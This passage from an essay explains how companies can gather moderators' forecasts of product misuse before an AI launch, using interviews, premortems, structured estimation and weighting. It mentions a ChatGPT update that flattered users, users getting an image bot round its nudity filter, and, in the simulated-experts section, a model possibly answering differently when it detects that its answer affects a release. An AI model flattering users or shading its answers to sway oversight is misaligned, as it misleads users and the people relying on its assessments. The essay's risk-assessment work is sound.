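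Suppose a moderator's warnings prove right 20% of the time, and the company delays ten launches because of them. The delays cost 20 in total. Two of the launches would have failed, causing harm of 20 each, so the delays prevent harm of 40, twice what they cost, even though most of the warnings were wrong.

But her warnings have to distinguish harmful launches from harmless ones. In the earlier example, the veterans who also warned before most harmless launches were right only about 11% of the time. That is barely above the threshold, and the company would do almost as well by delaying every launch or none.

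The threshold moves a great deal when the other numbers change:

| Situation | Harm | Share averted | Cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 50% | 2 | 10% |
| Warning too vague to show what to fix | 40 | 10% | 2 | 50% |
| Small precaution that works as well as a delay | 40 | 50% | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Company counts only a quarter of the harm | 10 | 50% | 2 | 40% |

The row on vague warnings is the best defence of OpenAI's decision in April 2025. If the testers could say only that the model felt off, a week's delay might not have changed the model or their impression of it. If they could say that it flattered people, a delay would have been more useful because the company could have tested for flattery. In the image-bot example, developers can tell from the moderator's warning about swimsuits and wet shirts exactly which requests to try. A specific warning therefore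 deserves more attention than a vague one, even when both are equally likely to come true.

What a company would lose by delaying is often a poor guide too, because it has other options, such as running one more test, releasing the product to fewer people, or switching off the riskiest feature. OpenAI argues that subtle problems sometimes show up only in real use. That is a better reason to release gradually and watch closely than to release to everyone, since OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group and misread the result.

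After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. But the pressure to attract users continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October 2025 the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

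The last row of the table may explain more lost warnings than bad judgment does. A company pays the whole cost of a delay, but much of the harm from a release falls on other people, such as the woman in the altered photograph. If the company bears only a quarter of the harm, through lawsuits or lost customers, it will reject a warning that has a 20% chance of being right, even if its executives believe the warning. A better forecast would change their decision only if it raised the probability above 40%. Fines and liability could also change it, because they make the company bear more of the harm.

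### What the law requires

European and British rules both require some assessment before release, but neither guarantees moderators a say. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none.

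The code names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A tool for humiliating strangers doesn't fit this list well, though companies must also look for other systemic risks. The code mentions expert interviews and consultation with affected communities as ways to gather information. A company could use these to consult moderators, or choose other methods and leave them out. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can fine companies from August 2026 if they breach the underlying duties.

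Britain's Online Safety Act comes closer to covering the image bot. It requires social networks and similar services to assess the risk of illegal content, and to reassess it before any significant change to their design or operation. Adding a bot that edits users' photographs in public would almost certainly count. Ofcom's guidance suggests that large or risky services also consult their own specialists, independent experts and users, but it leaves them considerable discretion. When Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026, it set out to examine, among other things, whether X had assessed the risk before changing the service.

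A British service can launch over a moderator's objection if it meets its other duties, but it must keep a written record of how it carried out its risk assessment and what it found. If the record includes the moderator's warning and her estimate of how likely the abuse was, Ofcom can later compare them with what users did.

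## How to turn what moderators know into usable estimates

A regulator can compare a moderator's estimate with what users did only if the estimate is a number that answers a clear question. Moderators rarely express what they know that way. Researchers in other fields have developed methods for turning experience into numbers, and a company could combine several of these methods before a launch. Nobody seems to have tried the full combination on moderators, so the evidence for each step comes from other groups, such as engineers, students and cybersecurity specialists.

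OpenAI consulted forecasters before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the model's system card, they predicted that the release would speed up the race among AI companies less if OpenAI waited another six months and publicised the launch more quietly. These forecasts were about competition, not deployment failures, and nobody can score the prediction about the delay because OpenAI did not wait the six months.

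A closer precedent is a pair of papers on AI-assisted cyberattacks that the research group SaferAI published in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which specialists supply judgments, superforecasters question their reasons, and language models stand in for further specialists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of using that procedure.

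### Recruiting the panel

The panel for the image bot should draw on different kinds of experience, so its members don't all make the same mistakes. It might include a volunteer moderator, a paid moderator who handles reported pictures, an investigator who traces organised harassment, and a former troll. At least one member should work in a language the company's staff don't speak. The organisers should prefer people who have watched many new features reach users.

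The panel also needs two or three experienced forecasters, and a developer who can explain what the filter blocks. Participants in a workshop of 22 specialists organised by Jackson and colleagues thought useful estimates required people who understood both the field and AI, and that such people were very scarce. A company can partly get around this shortage by briefing moderators on the product, which takes an afternoon, whereas a developer would need longer to learn what a moderator knows after eight years.

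Most people invited will decline. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Saeri and colleagues sent 826 invitations whose results they could track for their survey of 24 AI risks, and 163 people completed it. Both rates are close to 20%, so a company that wants ten panelists should expect to invite about fifty people.

The moderators who accept an invitation may also be the most worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this about their panel, which they recruited partly through an open form. Their experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, which may have been the ones that concerned them most. So a company should invite moderators from a list rather than advertise for people with concerns about AI. In addition, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and a panel like that could easily miss how people in Indonesia will use the bot.

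### Interviews about real incidents

If a moderator's knowledge is partly tacit, asking her what could go wrong will miss some of it. The *critical decision method*, which Klein and two colleagues described in 1989, is a way of interviewing people about one difficult incident at a time. The moderator first tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then draws up a timeline with her and marks the moments when she made a judgment or could have acted differently. For each of these moments, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen next, and what would have changed her mind.

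At the end, the interviewer asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. For example, if the moderator has described the week her forum banned a slur and members invented a replacement, the interviewer might ask whether they would have bothered if nobody else could see their posts. Her answer bears directly on whether the image bot should reply in public, though she may never have thought of it as a view about product design.

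Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the method to interview nurses who cared for premature babies, and the nurses described signs of infection that were missing from the medical literature. We don't know whether moderators have cues that are as reliable. People tend to remember the incidents in which they were right, so the interviewer should ask for one case where the moderator expected trouble that never came, and one where trouble surprised her.

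### Premortems

In a premortem, a group assumes that a plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Klein popularised the technique in a 2007 article. For the image bot, the facilitator might say that it is six weeks after launch, the company has switched the bot off, and everyone has ten minutes to explain what happened.

The 30% figure most often quoted in favour of premortems is weaker evidence than it sounds. Collins, in *The premortem*, traces it to a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess the quality of those reasons, but Klein's article cites the study as showing a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.

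Later experiments show fairly consistently that premortems make people less confident in a plan. Collins describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. Imagining the plan's failure reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also reports a fall in confidence, among 53 students who considered a university's plan for handling a security breach. But a fall in confidence is an improvement only for people who were too confident. It might help the image bot's developers, but a moderator who already expects the worst has little to gain from it.

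The most relevant experiment tested whether premortems help teams find real problems. According to Collins's summary, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave teams of experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in a real project's plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Judges found more risks that were both creative and plausible in the premortem teams' lists than in the brainstorming teams' lists. The premortem teams were also better at finding the serious problems that had come up unexpectedly in the real project. However, the 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, so there were only about 20 teams, and they all worked on the same plan.

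EFCOG, an association of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from the Savannah River nuclear site and judged them efficient at drawing out risks. It chose to review the technique because project teams there already thought it worked, so this is weaker evidence than the torpedo experiment.

Premortems can also point people towards the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, in tasks such as predicting basketball results or setting health goals. Those who imagined failing became less overconfident, but they put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as luck, and did no more than other participants to improve their results. Developers could likewise blame an imagined launch failure on "bad actors". The facilitator should therefore ask everyone for at least one cause that the company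 could change.

Panelists can write their lists alone, before they meet. Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between students who did a premortem individually and in groups, though with 43 students they could have missed a moderate one. Writing alone also keeps a senior employee from influencing the others' lists. Since imagining a disaster in detail can make it seem more likely, the panel should also imagine that the launch was uneventful, and each person should explain why hardly anyone tried to abuse the bot.

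Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in the American government, warn that the results can leak and that participants can use the exercise to water down or delay a plan. They therefore limited it to a trusted group and wrote nothing down. A company under Britain's Online Safety Act must record its risk assessment, so it can't keep everything unwritten. It could keep the scenarios, probabilities and reasons on file without naming who contributed each one.

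### Turning a story into questions

The interviews and premortems will produce stories. Each one has to become a question with a deadline and a test that an outsider could apply. The moderator's story about the image bot contains several:

| What the moderator expects | Question for the panel | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Users will get around the nudity filter | Within 7 days of release, will the bot publish at least 100 pictures that put a real person in swimwear or wet clothes they weren't wearing in the original? | Two reviewers check a random sample of the bot's pictures |
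| They will gang up on particular women | Within 30 days, will at least 20 accounts ask for edits of one private person's photographs on the same day? | The company's logs |
| It will become a scandal | Within 60 days, will a national newspaper report that the bot made a sexualised picture of an identifiable person without consent? | Someone outside the product team searches the press |

A moderator who predicts that users will get round the filter and that newspapers will report it might be right only about the users, who could get round it thousands of times without a newspaper noticing. Reviewers can estimate how many pictures qualify by checking a sample. If 12 of 10,000 sampled pictures qualify and the bot has published 2 million, the estimated total is 2,400.

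The survey by Saeri and colleagues shows how hard it is to write good definitions, even with testing. They first set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. After a trial showed that some AI risks might already exceed that every year, they raised it to $100 billion. But they left the upper limit of the category below, "severe", at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither category.

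The experts in the survey also made every estimate twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic" precautions. The average chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe fell from 21.5% to about 12%. The difference is hard to interpret because the survey did not specify the precautions, and the experts may have imagined different ones. A panel on the image bot should see the exact alternatives, such as "pictures appear in the public thread" and "only the user who asked can see the picture". If the company then releases a third version, the organisers should cancel the questions instead of marking anyone wrong.

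Some questions are easier to answer in parts. SaferAI's papers break the damage from a type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. The earlier formula for the image bot works the same way. The company can supply the number of users, and a red team can supply the filter's failure rate. The moderators then estimate what share of users will try and how many attempts they will make.

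If the moderators think that between one user in 10,000 and one in 100 will try, the estimated number of people who succeed will also vary a hundredfold. That range is wide, but the company can learn from it that its uncertainty is about how many users will try, and that another week of testing the filter won't reduce it much.

Breaking a question down also has drawbacks. Murray and colleagues point out that experts may each picture a different route to the same harm, so their partial answers don't fit together. They also note that any fixed set of steps leaves out other routes. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that very detailed models give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Four parts are probably enough for the image bot.

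### Two rounds of estimates

SaferAI collected its estimates with the IDEA protocol (*investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate*). Each person studies the question and answers it alone. The group compares answers and discusses the reasons behind them, but doesn't have to reach agreement. Everyone then gives a second answer in private, and the organisers combine the second answers. The private first answer matters because panelists who hear a confident colleague before forming their own view may move towards that colleague's answer.

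Under the protocol, a person estimating a quantity gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and then how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. A moderator might say that between 200 and 5,000 people will misuse the bot in the first week, that her best guess is 900, and that she is 70% confident in the range. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence by making people think about both extremes before they give a best guess.

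Specialists often have no practice at turning what they know into estimates. SaferAI gave its experts forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds and questioned the experts' reasons. Forecasters could do the same for moderators. If a moderator says that abuse will "obviously" start on the first day, a forecaster can ask how many of the last ten new features on her platform were abused on the first day.

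The nine experts worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Each expert estimated ten factors for AI systems at five levels of ability, which meant 50 sets of answers per round. Murray and colleagues say that this took weeks or months of part-time work. They also found odd answers. One expert was given a starting figure for attacks without AI and answered with a third of that figure, as if AI would hinder the attackers. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability. Tired people make mistakes like these, which is a good reason to ask moderators ten questions rather than fifty.

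The experts also differed in how they handled disagreement. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, since the others may know something they don't. For each expert, Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between distance from the group average and the width of the expert's range. It averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly widened their ranges when their guesses were far from the average. An outlier can still be right. For example, the only panelist who moderates in Bengali may have good reason to be confident about abuse in Bengali.

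SaferAI tried a simple check that a company could copy. Before sending an expert twelve probabilities to review, the researchers secretly replaced three of them, and the reasons given for them, with false ones. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was one person, and a reviewer who objects to everything would also pass. The check is informative only if the company also counts how many genuine figures the reviewer rejects.

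A survey without a meeting is cheaper and can include many more people. Of the 272 experts in Saeri and colleagues' anonymous survey, 214 completed all three rounds. Anonymity would suit a moderator who works for a contractor and doesn't want to contradict the client's head of product, but a forecaster couldn't ask her what she meant.

### Combining five answers

Suppose that, after the discussion, three moderators and two forecasters give these chances that users will get round the filter within a week, as defined in the table's first question. The right-hand column gives the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which are zero at 50% and grow without limit in magnitude as a probability approaches 0 or 1.

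| Panelist | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| First moderator | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Second moderator | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| Third moderator | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| First forecaster | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Second forecaster | 0.15 | −1.73 |

The median is 0.40. The average of the log-odds is −0.45, or a probability of 0.39. The two methods nearly agree here, but if the second forecaster had said 0.01, the median would stay at 0.40 and the log-odds average would fall to 0.26. Averaging log-odds gives extreme answers more influence than taking the median does, which is sensible if the people who give them have good reasons but risky if they are careless.

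Neither figure shows how divided the panel is. Averaging log-odds within each group gives 57% for the moderators and 17% for the forecasters, so hardly anybody on the panel believes the combined figure of 39%. That figure also depends on the panel having three moderators and two forecasters. With two typical moderators and three typical forecasters, it would be about 31%. The organisers should report both groups' figures alongside the combined one and find out why they differ.

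Suppose the forecasters started from a base rate, with 10% of comparable launches having led to abuse on this scale. That figure would be hard to establish, because incident databases don't record launches without incidents. If all five people knew the base rate and used it, the organisers should keep the 39%, since averaging the base rate in would count it twice. If only the forecasters knew it, the best remedy is to tell the moderators and ask again. If there is no time for that, the organisers could treat the base rate as a sixth answer, which lowers the result to 32%, or give it as much weight as the whole panel, which lowers it to 21%. No single weight is correct, because the choice depends on how similar the earlier launches were to this one.

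The panel can also use the base rate to check its reasoning. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11, while 39% means odds of about 0.63. Anyone who accepts both numbers is claiming that this bot's particular features multiply the odds by 5.7, and the panel should be able to name those features. The moderators could point to the public thread and to anyone's ability to edit anyone else's photograph. If the panel agrees after discussion that these features only triple the odds, the estimate should be 25%.

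Some decisions don't depend on the choice of method. All these figures are well above the 10% at which a delay was worth its cost in the earlier example, so the company should delay regardless of the method. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest using several rough models and checking whether they rank the precautions in the same order, even if their totals differ.

### Giving more weight to accurate people

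The calculation so far gives every panelist equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that gives more weight to panelists who do better on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, but the panelists don't. For each question, panelists give a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that they think has a 5% chance of being too low.

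If someone is well calibrated, about 18 of 20 true answers will fall between her outer values. If only ten do, she is overconfident. Anyone can capture all twenty by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones. A person's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her score for narrowness, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

Test questions for moderators could come from the records of earlier launches. For example, of the first 1,000 reports about a platform's new voice rooms, how many were about sexual harassment? How many days passed before users found a way around a particular word filter? General-knowledge questions would be easier to write but wouldn't test how well moderators estimate what happens after a launch.

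The evidence for weighting is good but mixed. In 2017 Colson and Cooke, who invented the method, re-examined 33 professional studies, using most of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Weighting beat equal treatment in 26 of the 33 on a score that combined calibration with narrowness. Equal treatment did somewhat better on calibration alone, but the weighted answers won overall because they were much more precise.

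SaferAI gave its experts equal weight, and a company's first panel probably should too, because a lucky panelist can easily look skilled on a dozen test questions. The weighting may also matter less than people expect. In the example, counting each forecaster twice lowers the combined estimate from 39% to 32%. Unequal weights become more useful after several launches, when the company has its own record of who was right. Even then, a moderator whose probabilities are poor should stay on the panel if her scenarios keep coming true.

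### Simulated experts

A language model can answer in seconds, much faster than a panel. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in 2025, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, and the human experts expected AI to increase total risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much.

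Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but the model made some mistakes that are clear even without knowing the true risks. It sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI system, although the instructions said that each system could do everything the weaker ones could. Its five characters also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. That may be a bad sign, because they all draw on the same model's knowledge and probably share its errors. Murray and colleagues advise against using either group's exact numbers to make decisions yet.

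Newer models are much stronger, but they still lack moderators' unpublished knowledge. The simulated and human experts also disagreed most about quantities, such as how many people will try, and these are moderators' most valuable estimates.

Jackson and colleagues also object that AI systems would be helping to judge the risks of AI systems built in the same way. A model might share the image bot's blind spots, or answer differently if it can detect that its answer affects a release. They expect policymakers to trust human experts more, even where the models are equally accurate. A cautious company could use simulated experts to test its questions before the panel meets, because if five simulated moderators interpret "degrading" in five ways, real ones will too.

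### Testing whether moderators forecast better

With one change, the same procedure would test the claim that moderators anticipate misuse better than developers do. Researchers would give both groups the same briefing and questions, then compare their first-round answers, because during the discussion each group learns some of what the other knows.

The main difficulty is the number of questions. For each question, the researchers would subtract one group's squared error from the other's. Suppose that these differences have a standard deviation *σ* of 0.15, and that the researchers want to detect an average difference *δ* of 0.02 in Brier score. To have an 80% chance of finding it with the usual 5% significance test, they need

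*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ* / *δ*)²

questions. This is (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)², or 21², which is about 440.

A larger gap would take far fewer questions to detect. The superforecasters' combined forecasts in Tetlock's tournament beat those of ordinary participants by 0.049, and about 73 questions would be enough to detect a gap of that size. With 50 questions, the researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.06 or more. A small trial that found no difference between moderators and developers would therefore be only weak evidence that the two groups forecast equally well.

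The figure of 440 assumes independent questions, but the outcomes of questions about the same launch are related. If the public ignores the image bot, every forecast that people will abuse it will be wrong. Suppose the researchers ask ten questions per launch, and the differences for questions about the same launch have a correlation of 0.2. They then need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many questions, or about 1,230 questions on 123 launches. No single company releases that many products in a reasonable time, but several companies could pool their results and also count new features and large updates as launches.

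This is still easier than checking forecasts of the catastrophes that concern Jackson and colleagues, because launches of ordinary products happen every week.

### Pay, credit and distress

The work can be unpleasant. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) review evidence that content moderators suffer from intrusive thoughts, insomnia and depression, and that some red-teamers report similar symptoms. They think red teaming carries an extra risk because testers have to play an abuser and help create the material. As a parallel, they cite an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. But the red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks.

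Forecasting abuse should be easier on people than producing it, since panelists can work from written descriptions and never need to see a degrading picture. The interviews are the riskiest part, because a moderator has to go back over a bad incident in detail, and the method works best with incidents she remembers vividly. She should choose the incident herself, know the questions beforehand, and be able to stop without losing her fee. The premortem also needs some care, particularly with panelists whom strangers have harassed. Pendse and colleagues note that many moderators are not employees of the companies they work for and may have no health cover for therapy, so the organisers should offer to pay for therapy.

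Volunteer moderators already do a lot of unpaid work for platforms, and a company that asks them for forecasts should pay them what it pays other specialists. At the roughly $100 an hour that OpenAI's outside testers apparently earned, ten people working 20 hours each would cost $20,000, or 1% of the $2 million that a delay cost in the earlier example.

The company could pay a bonus for accuracy, provided that it uses the right formula. Suppose a moderator believes that the chance of abuse is *q* but reports *p*. She should expect a Brier score of

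*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If her bonus falls in proportion to her score, she can expect to earn most by saying what she thinks. A single prize for the best forecaster would spoil this, because people who want to finish first have a reason to exaggerate and hope to be lucky. Paying for each danger that a moderator names would be worse still.

Credit is harder to arrange than pay. According to Pendse and colleagues, many moderators have to sign non-disclosure agreements, so few people know what they do and the moderators seldom learn what difference it made. Saeri and colleagues listed many of their experts as co-authors and kept their individual answers anonymous, which would work for some moderators. Others have spent years angering trolls and would not want their names on a public document about how to stop them. Moderators should at least learn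 how their forecasts turned out, since they can't improve without knowing, and whether the company changed anything because of them.
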